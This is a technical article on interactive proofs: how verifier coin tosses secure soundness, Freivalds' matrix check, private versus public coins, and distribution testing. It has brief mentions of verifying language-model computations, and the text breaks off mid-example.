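# Verifier randomness and the soundness of interactive proofs when the prover can predict the verifier

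## Interactive proofs and what the verifier's coins do

An interactive proof is a conversation in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power, and it may be lying. The verifier has too little time to decide alone whether the statement is true, so it asks the prover questions, chosen partly by tossing coins, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the notion in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985) and compared it with teaching. A proof in a book must cover every possible question in advance, while a lecturer need only answer the questions that students ask. László Babai independently proposed a close relative of interactive proofs in the same year.

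*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler 2022) gives the example of a business that stores its data with a cloud provider and later asks the provider to run a program on them. The business wants assurance that the answer is right without repeating the computation, so it sends the provider a series of challenges and checks the responses. The challenges expose a dishonest provider through what Thaler calls "the element of surprise", because the provider cannot predict the next one. A provider that could predict the challenges could prepare consistent responses in advance.

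### Completeness and soundness

The verifier is a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. In the journal version of the founding paper, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, equip it with a random tape, an endless string of random bits that it reads from left to right. To toss a coin is to read the next bit. Two conditions turn the conversation into a proof. Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016), in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins*, state them with two adjustable bounds, c and s:

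- *Completeness.* If the statement is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least c when it talks to the honest prover.
- *Soundness.* If the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever strategy the prover follows.

The soundness error is the smallest valid s, which is the highest probability with which any prover strategy can make the verifier accept a false claim. By convention c is 2/3 and s is 1/3, but the exact values matter little because repetition can reduce the error. The probabilities are taken over the verifier's coins. The prover may also toss coins, but this doesn't help it, because its best fixed strategy does at least as well as any random mixture of fixed strategies.

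Once the verifier's program is fixed, the soundness condition must hold against every possible prover, including one whose designer has read the whole program. Sudan and Sastry (2003) show, in *Lecture 12* of an MIT course on complexity, how such a prover would choose its answers. Let p(h) be the highest probability of acceptance that the prover can still achieve after a conversation h. When the prover is about to answer, p(h) is the maximum of p(h, a) over all answers a. When the verifier is about to ask, p(h) is the average of p(h, q) over all questions q, each weighted by its probability given h. A prover with enough computing power can work backwards from the end of the conversation to find the best answer at every point.

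The recursion assumes that the prover has the verifier's program, which it needs to compute those weights. The prover does not know the outcome of the next toss, so the recursion takes an average at each of the verifier's turns. Soundness limits the value of the whole recursion to at most s for every false statement, so publishing the program does not weaken soundness. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that the verifier (B in their notation) need not trust or even know the machine it is interacting with, and that "It is enough for B to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses."

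A proof in the strict sense is sound against provers of unlimited power, so a more capable prover gains no advantage as long as the verifier's coins are random and arrive on time. An argument is sound only against provers with bounded computing power. Thaler explains that convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist for an argument, as long as finding one would take exorbitant computation, typically because the prover would have to break a cryptosystem. A more capable prover can therefore in principle defeat an argument by doing more computation.

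Coins also widen the range of problems a verifier can check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a written proof that a reader can check quickly. For example, a completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of the input length, however long the computation takes. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger. The problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a theorem written IP = PSPACE. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir proved the harder half, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The other half follows from the recursion above, which takes a very long time but little memory. Goldreich and Leshkowitz note that if the verifier has no coins, interactive proofs exist only for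 NP.

### Program, used coins, unused coins

People who worry that a prover can "predict the verifier" may mean that it knows the verifier's program, the coins the verifier has already used, or the coins the verifier has yet to use. These three cases have sharply different consequences.

Letting the prover know the verifier's program does not weaken soundness, for the reason just given. If the verifier is an AI model, its program includes its weights and instructions. The random numbers it uses while running count as coins, not as part of the program.

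Whether the prover can safely learn the coins a verifier has already used depends on the protocol. In a public-coin protocol, the verifier's messages are its fresh coins, which it reveals as soon as it tosses them. Babai's version had this form and called the verifier Arthur and the all-powerful prover Merlin, so these protocols are also called Arthur–Merlin games. The soundness bound already allows for Merlin seeing every past toss. In a private-coin protocol, the verifier keeps some coins hidden and sends only messages computed from them. Leaking those coins can destroy soundness. For example, in the well-known protocol for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic (that no relabelling turns one into the other), the hidden coin is the correct answer to the verifier's question.

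A protocol that needs randomness for soundness is not sound against a prover that learns all the verifier's coins in advance, while it can still choose its claim and its answers. If the verifier would accept some false claim of a given size on that string of coins, given suitable answers, the prover can make that claim and succeed with certainty, however small the protocol's soundness error. If there is no such claim, the verifier never accepts a false claim of that size on that string, so the string could be written into the verifier's program and no coins would be needed.

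### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 shows all of this on a small scale. A prover sends an n-by-n matrix C and claims that it is the product of two known matrices A and B. Multiplying A by B by the standard method takes n³ multiplications. The verifier instead tosses n coins to form a vector r of 0s and 1s, computes Br, A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if A(Br) = Cr. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

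A correct C always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the short proof. Let D = AB − C, the matrix of errors. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry D_jk. Suppose every coin has been tossed except the one for the k-th entry of r. Entry j of Dr is then a fixed number, plus D_jk if the last coin comes up 1. The coin's two outcomes give different values, and at most one of them can be zero, so the check catches the error with probability at least 1/2.

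Take 2-by-2 matrices, written row by row:

- A = (1, 2 / 3, 4)
- B = (2, 0 / 1, 2)
- AB = (4, 4 / 10, 8)

Now suppose the prover learns in advance that the verifier will use r = (1, 1). Multiplying a matrix by this vector adds up each row, so the verifier checks only the row sums, which for AB are 8 and 18. The prover submits C = (8, 0 / 0, 18), which has the correct row sums even though all four entries are wrong. The verifier computes Br = (2, 3), A(Br) = (8, 18) and Cr = (8, 18), and accepts because the last two are equal.

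The trick works for any r that the prover knows. The prover chooses a row of errors, not all zero, whose dot product with r is zero, and adds it to any row of the true product. If r = (1, 0), the errors go in the second column. If r = (0, 1), they go in the first, and if r = (0, 0), any answer passes.

If the prover has to hand over the same C before the verifier tosses its coins, it faces four equally likely vectors:

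| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (8, 0) | fail |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (0, 18) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 18) | pass |

The false product now passes half the time, the highest rate possible for any false product. The verifier can announce r at this point because it already has C and computes both sides of the comparison itself, and nothing the prover says afterwards changes A, B, C or r. Freivalds' check is therefore a public-coin protocol.

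In symbols, a prover who must choose C first achieves

max over C ≠ AB of Pr_r[A(Br) = Cr] = 1/2,

while a prover who sees r first achieves

average over r of (max over C ≠ AB of [A(Br) = Cr]) = 1,

where the square bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. Both provers know the verifier's program completely and both have unlimited computing power. The formulas differ only in whether the choice of C comes before or after the draw of r.

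### Repetition

An error of 1/2 is too high for most purposes, so the verifier repeats the test with a fresh vector each time and accepts only if every round passes. The error after k rounds is at most (1/2)^k because, as the lecture notes *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis* put it, the random bits in each trial are independent. For 20 rounds that gives

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

a little under one in a million. The cost is 60n² multiplications, or sixty million for n = 1,000, still far below a billion. The prover may watch all the earlier vectors go by. With the matrices settled and the next vector fresh, Zhang and colleagues point out, the bound of 1/2 holds for each round after every possible history.

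When a protocol lets an honest prover fail sometimes, the verifier accepts if most trials pass, rather than only if all of them do. Sudan and Sastry add that the verifier can run the trials of an interactive proof in parallel, without adding rounds, because its questions in each trial depend only on what happened in that trial.

Repetition helps much less against a prover who knows the vectors in advance. To pass all twenty rounds, this prover needs a nonzero row of errors whose product with each of the twenty vectors is zero. This gives twenty equations, so if the matrices have more than twenty columns, a nonzero solution always exists and the prover is certain to pass, despite the one-in-a-million bound. Tiny matrices are an exception. The products of a 2-by-2 matrix with two vectors that point in different directions determine the matrix completely, so no false C passes both checks. But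 a verifier that relies on this does more work than multiplying the matrices would take, and it no longer needs the coins.

A verifier can also reduce the error in a single round by drawing the entries of r from a larger set. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a system for checking the computations of language models, draws them from a finite field F (a finite set of numbers with its own addition, subtraction, multiplication and division) and obtains an error of at most 1/|F|. With a field of about 2^61 elements, the chance of accepting a wrong answer in one round is less than 1 in 10^18. This check also gives no protection if the prover learns r before answering, because for any known r and any matrix with at least two columns, the prover can choose a row of errors that cancels out when multiplied by r.

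The arithmetic so far assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues use a person as the verifier, checking a language model's claim about a product of 20-by-20 matrices. At the human error rate they assume, the probability of accepting a false claim after five rounds is at most about 3.3 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for a perfect verifier. Each added round also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake, and after five rounds the probability of accepting a true claim is guaranteed to be at least about 91 percent.

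The number of rounds a verifier needs depends heavily on how likely one random question is to expose a false claim. In another of their examples, an organizer checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, choosing one at random each time. If the schedule violates only one requirement, each check has a 1-in-100 chance of selecting it. If the organizer carries out 90 percent of the checks correctly, it takes 332 passed checks to bring the false-acceptance bound down to 5 percent, compared with five for the matrix product.

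### Commit first, then challenge

These calculations require the prover to commit itself before the verifier draws the challenge. In Freivalds' check, the prover does this by handing over C. In the scheduling example, the schedule and the source records stay fixed throughout, and the organizer writes out the full list of requirements before the dialogue begins. In a protocol with many rounds, the prover must give its answer in each round before the verifier draws the coins that will test it.

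The rule requires the verifier to draw the challenge r after receiving C, which is stricter than requiring it to send r after receiving C. A verifier could draw r early, keep it secret and send it once C has arrived. In theory the error is still 1/2, but the guarantee then also depends on r staying secret, and a prover who can read the verifier's memory or files can learn r before sending C. If the verifier draws r after receiving C, it has no stored challenge to protect while it waits.

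The order of events also explains why the transcript of a successful interactive proof does not convince anyone who was absent. Thaler describes a verifier showing the transcript to a third party, who has no reason to believe it, because soundness requires that the prover did not know the next challenge when it sent each response, and the transcript alone cannot establish that. In the 2-by-2 example, a transcript that lists C = (8, 0 / 0, 18), r = (1, 1) and a pass looks the same whether the verifier drew r after receiving C and had bad luck, or the prover already knew r when it wrote C.

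If the object is too large to send or must stay secret, the prover can instead send a commitment, a message that fixes a value so that the prover cannot change it later. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a method for proving that a language model produced a given output, has the prover commit before the auditor draws r, and it states that the error bound for Freivalds' check applies to a fixed incorrect product. The auditor must also be able to multiply the matrices by r to compare A(Br) with Cr, and a commitment to secret model weights does not let it do that. It needs the weights themselves, authenticated openings of the commitment, or some further proof that the prover did the multiplication correctly.

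## Private coins, public coins and the theorem that relates them

In Freivalds' check, the verifier does not need to hide its coins, because it tosses them after the prover has sent its matrix. Other interactive proofs seem to depend on secrecy. The verifier uses a coin toss to make up a question, hides the result of the toss, and checks whether the prover can work it out. The standard example is a proof that two graphs are not isomorphic.

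### A question with a hidden answer

A graph is a set of numbered points, called vertices, with lines called edges between some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one turns it into the other. To show that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover only has to send the renumbering, so the problem is in NP. To show that they are not isomorphic, the prover would have to rule out all n! renumberings of n vertices. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) presents graph non-isomorphism as a problem that has an interactive proof but is not known to be in NP.

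Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found the proof, which Babai and Moran (1988) called "strikingly simple". Given two graphs G1 and G2, each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin to pick G1 or G2 and renumbers its vertices at random. It sends the resulting graph H and keeps the coin and the renumbering secret.
2. The prover replies with 1 or 2, for the graph it thinks the verifier picked.
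3. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H is isomorphic to only one of them. A prover with unlimited computing power can tell which one, so it is always right.

If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover's claim is false and H contains no information about the coin. Suppose G1 and G2 are both paths on the vertices 1, 2 and 3, and the middle vertex is 1 in G1 and 2 in G2. The coin and the renumbering together have 2 × 6 = 12 equally likely outcomes. H is a path whose middle vertex is 1, 2 or 3, and each of these paths results from four outcomes, two starting from G1 and two from G2. A cheating prover therefore succeeds with probability 1/2 in each round, however much computing power it has, and survives 20 rounds with probability (1/2)^20.

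Arora and Barak compare the protocol to a taste test. Marla says she can tell Coke from Pepsi. Arthur pours the two drinks into unmarked cups while her back is turned, then asks her to identify them. They repeat this 50 times, and if she is right every time, he can believe her. But if she can see him pour, she can answer correctly without being able to taste the difference.

A prover that sees the verifier's coin is in the same position. It repeats the coin back, which raises its success rate in each round from 1/2 to 1, so extra rounds don't help the verifier. Learning only the renumbering is almost as useful. The prover undoes the renumbering on H and recovers G1 or G2 with its original numbering, which reveals the coin unless the two graphs were identical. The verifier only has to keep the coin and the renumbering secret until the reply arrives. It picks new ones each round, so it could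 publish the old ones after every round without harm.

### What Goldwasser and Sipser proved

This example suggests that private coins let a verifier check more kinds of claims than public coins do, and Babai and Moran wrote that the private-coin classes "seem at first wider". The definitions also had different aims. Babai wanted his public-coin definition to extend NP only enough to include certain problems about groups of matrices, while Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff hoped their private-coin definition would capture the widest possible class of efficiently checkable claims.

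Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that the two kinds of proof are equally powerful. Write IP[k] for the class of problems that have a private-coin proof with k messages, counting both directions, and AM[k] for the class that have a public-coin proof with k messages. Then

IP[k] ⊆ AM[k + 2].

For any private-coin proof, there is a public-coin proof of the same claims with at most two more messages. The inclusion of AM[k] in IP[k] is immediate, since a verifier that is allowed to hide its coins may also reveal them. Babai and Moran called the theorem surprising at the time, and two decades later Arora and Barak still thought readers should find it "quite surprising".

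Protocols with a fixed number of messages don't need the two extra messages, because Babai had shown that any public-coin proof of this kind can be compressed to two messages. The verifier sends a random string and the prover answers it. Graph non-isomorphism must therefore have a two-message proof in which the verifier hides nothing. Arora and Barak present an argument that uses this proof to show that if graph isomorphism were NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists do not expect that collapse.

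### Counting the possible questions

The public-coin proof for graphs uses the set of graphs H that the verifier could have sent in the private-coin protocol. Suppose first that neither graph has any symmetry, so every nontrivial renumbering changes it. Each graph then has n! renumbered copies. If the graphs are isomorphic, they have the same copies and the set has n! members; if not, they share no copies and the set has 2·n!. The prover can therefore show that the graphs are not isomorphic by convincing the verifier that the set has 2·n! members rather than n!.

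Graphs with symmetries have fewer copies, so Arora and Barak count pairs instead. The set S contains every pair (H, σ) in which H is a copy of G1 or G2 and σ is a renumbering that leaves H unchanged. A path on three vertices has three copies, each with two such renumberings (the trivial one and the one that swaps the ends), which gives six pairs. A triangle has one copy, but all six renumberings leave it unchanged, so it also gives six pairs. S therefore has 12 elements (2·3!) for a path and a triangle, and 6 elements (3!) for two paths. Counting copies alone would have given 4 and 3.

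The verifier cannot count S, because n! is already about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20 vertices. It can check that a given pair belongs to S if the prover also sends the renumbering that turns G1 or G2 into H. This check is enough for the set-size protocol of Goldwasser and Sipser. Let K = 2·n! be the size the prover claims, and choose k so that 2^k lies between 2K and 4K.

1. The verifier picks a random hash function h, which assigns a string of k bits to every possible element, and a random k-bit target y. It sends both to the prover.
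2. The prover looks for an element x of S with h(x) = y, and sends x along with the proof that it belongs to S.
3. The verifier accepts if the proof is valid and h(x) really equals y.

The larger the set, the more likely some element hits the target. The hash function has to come from a pairwise independent family, which means that for any two different elements x and x′, the pair (h(x), h(x′)) is equally likely to be any of the 2^k × 2^k possible pairs. One such family is h(x) = ax + b, where a and b are random members of a finite field and the output is truncated to k bits if the field is larger than that. Before truncation, only one choice of a and b sends x to y and x′ to y′, namely a = (y − y′)/(x − x′) and b = y − ax, so every pair of values has the same probability.

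For the three-vertex graphs K is 12, so k is 5 and there are 32 possible targets.

If the graphs are isomorphic, S has six elements, which hash to at most six values. The target is one of those values with probability at most 6/32, or about 19 percent. If it is not, the prover has no x to send.

If the graphs differ, S has 12 elements, and each hits the target with probability 1/32. Adding these up gives 12/32, which is slightly too high because it counts a case twice when two elements hit at once. There are 66 pairs of elements, and each pair hits together with probability 1/32² = 1/1,024. The prover can therefore answer with probability at least

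12/32 − 66/1,024 = 318/1,024,

or about 31 percent.

The same calculation works for any n. With p = K/2^k, which lies between 1/4 and 1/2, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most p/2 and a true one with probability at least p − p²/2, which is at least 3p/4. Repetition widens this narrow gap. In 1,000 runs on the three-vertex graphs, an honest prover can expect at least 310 successes and a cheating one at most about 188. Arora and Barak have the verifier accept if the share of successes is at least 0.6p, which here is 225 in 1,000. A cheating prover reaches that threshold less than 1 percent of the time.

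The honest prover never failed in the private-coin protocol, but in the public-coin protocol it fails many single runs and still has a small chance of being rejected after repetition. A more careful version of the set-size protocol removes that chance.

The prover sees every coin in this protocol before it replies, but this doesn't help it cheat, because S has too few elements and the prover cannot add more. The hidden coin and the count depend on the same fact. If two graphs without symmetries are isomorphic, each H can arise in two ways, once from each graph. This is why H does not reveal the coin, and also why the set of possible H is only half as large as it would be if the graphs were not isomorphic.

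Babai and Moran gave a different count for the same problem. Suppose two connected graphs have a and b symmetries, and the graph formed by placing them side by side has c. Then c = ab if the two graphs are not isomorphic, and c = 2ab if they are, because swapping them is then also a symmetry. For example, a path and a triangle give 2 × 6 = 12, and two paths give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The prover shows that a and b are large and that c is small. To show that c is small, it shows that the combined graph has many copies, since the number of copies is the number of renumberings divided by c.

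### From graphs to all interactive proofs

*On Round Complexity and Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* (Leshkowitz, 2017) explains how the general conversion from private to public coins changes the prover's task. The prover must show that most sequences of coins would have led the verifier to accept, whereas in the original protocol it had to get through one conversation, for one secret sequence.

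Suppose that a private-coin verifier tosses 20 coins, which gives 1,048,576 possible sequences, and then asks one question. Call a sequence good if the verifier would accept on it, given the prover's answers. Suppose also that, when the claim is true, all the sequences are good and 1,024 of them lead to each of 1,024 questions. The prover uses the set-size protocol twice, following a scheme that *Advanced Complexity Theory* (Sudan and Glasser, 2007) sets out for proofs with one question. It first shows that about 1,024 questions each have enough good sequences leading to them. It then answers one particular question and shows that, with that answer, about 1,024 good sequences lead to the question.

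If the claim is false and the soundness error is 1/1,024, only 1,024 sequences are good in total. If the prover can answer 1,024 questions, each has one good sequence on average, and the second count is far too low. If all the good sequences belong to a single question, the first count is far too low. With 32 questions and 32 good sequences for each, both counts are too low by a factor of 32. The verifier doesn't need to know the right numbers in advance, because the prover announces them and their product must equal the total number of sequences.

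In real protocols, some questions are more likely than others. Goldwasser and Sipser group questions of roughly equal probability into clusters and work with the heaviest cluster. For a protocol with several rounds, they repeat this in each round. According to Leshkowitz, each round shrinks the gap between the claimed and the true number of good sequences by a factor proportional to the length of the input. The private-coin protocol therefore has to start with a very small soundness error, which usually means repeating it many times before converting it. Picking the cluster at random instead, with heavier clusters more likely, shrinks the gap by only a constant factor per round.

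Holenstein and Künzler (2018), in *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities*, reduced the verifier's work in the conversion. In their protocol the prover helps the verifier draw a random message together with a number that is supposed to be the message's probability. A dishonest prover can distort the draw, but on average the stated number is at least as large as the true probability of getting that message. Soundness needs this guarantee because a cheating prover tries to steer the verifier towards the few coin sequences on which the verifier would accept, and the guarantee stops the prover from understating, on average, how likely it has made a message. The public-coin verifier runs the original verifier's program only once. For protocols with a constant number of rounds, the conversion worsens completeness and soundness by an arbitrarily small constant.

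Other conversions use more rounds to save something else. Leshkowitz (2022), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, turns a private-coin proof that uses r coins into a public-coin proof that uses only a constant multiple of r coins and about r/log r rounds. The theorem IP = PSPACE gives another conversion, because the interactive proofs for PSPACE problems are public-coin. One can restate any private-coin proof as a PSPACE problem and use the public-coin proof for that problem, but this takes many rounds and a lot of work by the prover.

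Theorists still use the 1986 conversion. *Separating QMA from QCIP with a Classical Oracle* (2026) applies it to verifiers that look things up in a very large table. After the conversion, the verifier only has to toss coins and save the replies during the conversation, and it can do all its lookups afterwards. *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2026) combines the conversion with a quantum search technique to get public-coin proofs in which a quantum verifier reads much less of its input.

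### Secrecy and freshness

The theorem concerns which claims have interactive proofs, or in Goldwasser and Sipser's words power "with respect to language recognition". It guarantees that a claim with a private-coin proof also has a proof in which the verifier keeps no secrets. As Leshkowitz puts it, the verifier does not need clever questions that hide secrets, and can "ask random questions (which hide nothing)". This requires a different protocol, since the theorem does not make any existing private-coin protocol safe to run in the open. The protocol with the shuffled graph, for example, is still worthless against a prover that sees the coin. The guarantee holds for verifiers that run in polynomial time and can read their whole input, but it fails for some weaker verifiers.

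Arthur must still draw those questions from fresh coin tosses. Merlin may see every past toss, but Arora and Barak note that he cannot predict Arthur's later ones.

In the set-size protocol, h and y have to be independent of the set S. Arora and Barak note that for any hash function that compresses enough, there is a large set whose members all have the same hash value. So the verifier has to draw h and y after the prover has named its two graphs. A prover that learned them earlier could try one pair of isomorphic graphs after another until it found a pair whose set S contains an element that h maps to y. Each pair from a new isomorphism class has a chance of between about 1/9 and 1/4, so the prover would typically succeed within a handful of tries. Repeating the protocol makes each try less likely to work, but the prover can keep trying as long as it has computing time.

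If the graphs are already fixed, learning h and y early doesn't help the prover, which would see them before replying anyway. Babai and Moran concluded from this that if humanity could agree on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, the string could replace Arthur's opening move, and Merlin's reply would be worth keeping for later generations. This works only for proofs in which the coins come first. A string already known to everyone is no use if Arthur has to toss again after hearing from Merlin and Merlin then has to reply.

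The general conversion also needs fresh coins partway through the conversation. The prover announces how many questions there are before the verifier draws the first hash function, then chooses a question and an answer before the verifier draws the second. A prover that knew the second hash function in advance could pick a question and an answer for which one of the few good sequences hashes to the target.

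Verifiers that use hashing in place of coins, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, also rely on the public-coin form, because everyone can compute the hash function and its output can't be kept secret from the prover.

### The cost to the honest prover

The conversion gives the honest prover much more work. In the private-coin graph protocol, it only has to test whether H is isomorphic to G1 or to G2. In the public-coin protocol, it has to find an element of S with a given hash value, which Arora and Barak say seems harder than deciding whether the graphs are isomorphic. They left open whether a weaker prover could do this. For two different 20-vertex graphs, S has about 4.9 × 10^18 elements, and the expected number with the target hash value is about a quarter. A prover that could only try elements one by one would have to go through a large part of S each time.

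In the original theory this didn't matter, because the prover had unlimited computing power. It matters a lot when the prover is a company or a machine with limited computing power. A proof is doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in time polynomial in T, the time the computation itself takes, and the verifier runs in far less time than T. Soundness must still hold against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, asked which of these proofs can be made public-coin without losing their efficiency.

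The answer depends on whether one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography relies on them. The converted prover receives h and y and has to find coins ρ for which the original verifier would have sent a message V(ρ) with h(V(ρ)) = y. Computing y from ρ is easy, but the prover has to invert that computation. Salil Vadhan showed in 2000 that if one-way functions exist, no black-box conversion can keep every honest prover efficient. A black-box conversion runs the original prover and verifier without using anything about how they work inside. Arnon and Rothblum extended this result to doubly efficient proofs. They also proved a rough converse. If one-way functions of a certain kind do not exist, then every doubly efficient private-coin proof with a small enough soundness error has a doubly efficient public-coin counterpart with about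 the same number of rounds.

If modern cryptography is secure, there is therefore probably no efficient general-purpose conversion. Particular protocols may still be easy to convert, and Arnon and Rothblum describe the protocols behind the negative results as "arguably contrived". A protocol is easy to convert if the prover can quickly count the coin sequences that fit the conversation so far. The two parties can then rebuild the conversation one bit at a time, using an idea that Arnon and Rothblum trace to Joe Kilian.

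Suppose that the prover has claimed that N sequences fit the conversation so far, and that A sequences would really lead the verifier to accept. For the next bit of the verifier's message, the prover states how many sequences fit a 0 and how many fit a 1. These numbers, N₀ and N₁, have to add up to N. The verifier then picks 0 with probability N₀/N and 1 with probability N₁/N. Let A₀ and A₁ be the true numbers of accepting sequences after each choice. The average of the new ratio of accepting to claimed sequences is

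(N₀/N)(A₀/N₀) + (N₁/N)(A₁/N₁) = (A₀ + A₁)/N = A/N.

The prover's numbers cancel out because overstating N₀ sends the verifier that way more often but proportionally lowers the ratio of accepting sequences to claimed ones there. At the start, A/N is at most the original soundness error. At the end, a single sequence is left, on which the verifier either accepts or rejects. The chance of accepting a false claim is therefore no higher than in the private-coin protocol.

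This method takes many rounds. *Advanced Complexity Theory* (Sudan and Oshman, 2009) gives a figure of about n log n for graph non-isomorphism, where the private-coin protocol needs two messages. But the method keeps the prover efficient whenever the verifier tosses few coins. With 10 coins, for example, the prover can list all 1,024 sequences and count them exactly.

Converting private coins to public ones can make the prover inefficient, and recent work on doubly efficient proofs treats this as a constraint on design. Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, build doubly efficient proofs for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial space and in time up to n^O(√(log n / log log n)), which is somewhat more than polynomial. Their main tool proves many statements together with little more communication than one statement needs.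 *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) describes this kind of batching as the main technical contribution of both their result and the best earlier one. The batching method works only if the proof for a single statement is public-coin, and Berger and colleagues point out that the Goldwasser–Sipser conversion cannot supply such a proof because it does not keep the prover efficient. When a proof has to be practical for both sides, it is therefore safer to use public coins from the start than to convert a private-coin protocol afterwards.

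## Verification tasks where hidden randomness is strictly stronger

The Goldwasser–Sipser theorem does not cover verifiers that cannot read their whole input or that have too little memory to run the conversion. For these verifiers, private coins can be provably stronger. The main example is a verifier that checks a claim about a probability distribution it can access only through random samples.

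*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that sells a large dataset. A customer wants to know before paying that the data have certain statistical properties, and the company wants to reveal as little of the data as possible. The company knows the whole distribution, while the customer has a few records drawn at random from it.

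### Questions about a secret sample

*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) introduced interactive proofs for testing whether a distribution has a claimed property. A distribution D gives a probability to each number from 1 to N. The prover knows D completely. The verifier draws independent samples from D, and the prover does not see these samples. The usual completeness and soundness conditions apply, except that the verifier has to reject only if D is at distance ε or more from every distribution with the property. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of numbers.

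Their main example is the property that no two neighbouring numbers both have positive probability. The protocol has one question and one reply:

1. The verifier draws a number of samples proportional to 1/ε. For each one it tosses a coin, and adds 1 to the sample if the coin comes up heads. It sends the results and keeps the coins and the original samples secret.
2. The prover replies with the original samples.
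3. The verifier accepts if they are all correct.

If D is uniform on 1, 3 and 5, the honest prover is always right. For example, if the verifier sends 4, the original must have been 3, because 4 has probability zero under D.

Now suppose D is uniform on all the numbers from 1 to 6. A 4 is equally likely to be an unchanged 4 or a shifted 3, so the prover has to guess. It can be sure only when the verifier sends 1 or 7, which happens one time in six. Its chance of being right is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2 = 7/12 for one sample and about 1 in 48,000 for all 20 samples. A prover that saw the coins could undo every shift and would always pass.

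For this property, Chiesa and Gur proved that:

- with private coins, one round with O(1/ε) samples and about (log N)/ε bits of communication is enough;
- with public coins, any protocol that uses s samples and c bits of communication satisfies c·s = Ω̃(√N), however many rounds it has.

The tilde means that the bound omits logarithmic factors. For N = 10^12, the private-coin verifier sends about 40 bits per sample, and the number of samples does not depend on N. A public-coin protocol needs a product c·s of roughly a million, for example 1,000 samples and 1,000 bits. This separation is exponential and does not rest on any unproved assumption.

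### Why public coins fall short

The verifier's samples also stay secret in the public-coin protocols. But a public-coin verifier sends only fresh coin tosses, so it cannot ask the prover about its samples and could just as well draw them after the interaction ends.

Chiesa and Gur used this fact to limit what public coins can achieve for any property. Suppose a public-coin protocol uses s samples and c bits of communication. A verifier with no prover can simulate it by going through all the possible conversations, of which there are at most 2^c. It tests every conversation on the same O(c·s) samples, repeating the final check about c times to make an error on any of them unlikely. It then works backwards from the ends of the conversations, as a prover with unlimited computing power does when it plans its answers. This may take exponential time but needs no more samples, so c·s must be at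 least proportional to the number of samples needed without a prover.

The imitation fails for private coins because the verifier's message depends on its samples. In the example, the verifier can send 4 only if its sample is 3 or 4, so it cannot try every conversation on the same samples.

The Goldwasser–Sipser conversion fails for a related reason. The new verifier has to rerun the original verifier's program on coins that the prover names. This still works when the input is a table and the verifier can look up any entry, even if it reads only a small part of the table. When the input is a distribution, the original verifier's random choices include its samples. The prover could name whichever samples helped it, and the new verifier can neither rerun the draw nor look up how likely those samples were.

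### Sample counts for entropy and support size

Many common statistical quantities do not depend on how the outcomes are labelled. Examples are the support size (the number of outcomes with positive probability), the entropy (a measure of how spread out the distribution is) and the distance from the uniform distribution. Estimating them without a prover takes on the order of N/log N samples. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) showed that a two-message private-coin proof can verify them with about √N samples, but its honest prover needed more than polynomial time. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) reduced the honest prover's running time to roughly N steps.

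In the 2023 protocol, the verifier hides its samples among decoys, which are numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to N. It tosses a coin for each item on its list to choose between a sample and a decoy. The prover must state the approximate probability of every number on the list.

Suppose N is 12,000 and the prover claims that D is uniform on 6,000 numbers. In fact D has 8,000 possible outcomes: 6,000 with probability 1/12,000 each and 2,000 with probability 1/4,000 each. The verifier sends about 1,000 samples and 1,000 decoys.

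The verifier first checks the claim by counting how often 1,000 fresh samples match the earlier ones. If the claim were true, the expected number of matches would be 1,000 × 1,000/6,000, or about 167. The lie passes this check because half the samples have probability 1/12,000 and half have 1/4,000, which averages 1/6,000 and gives the same expected number.

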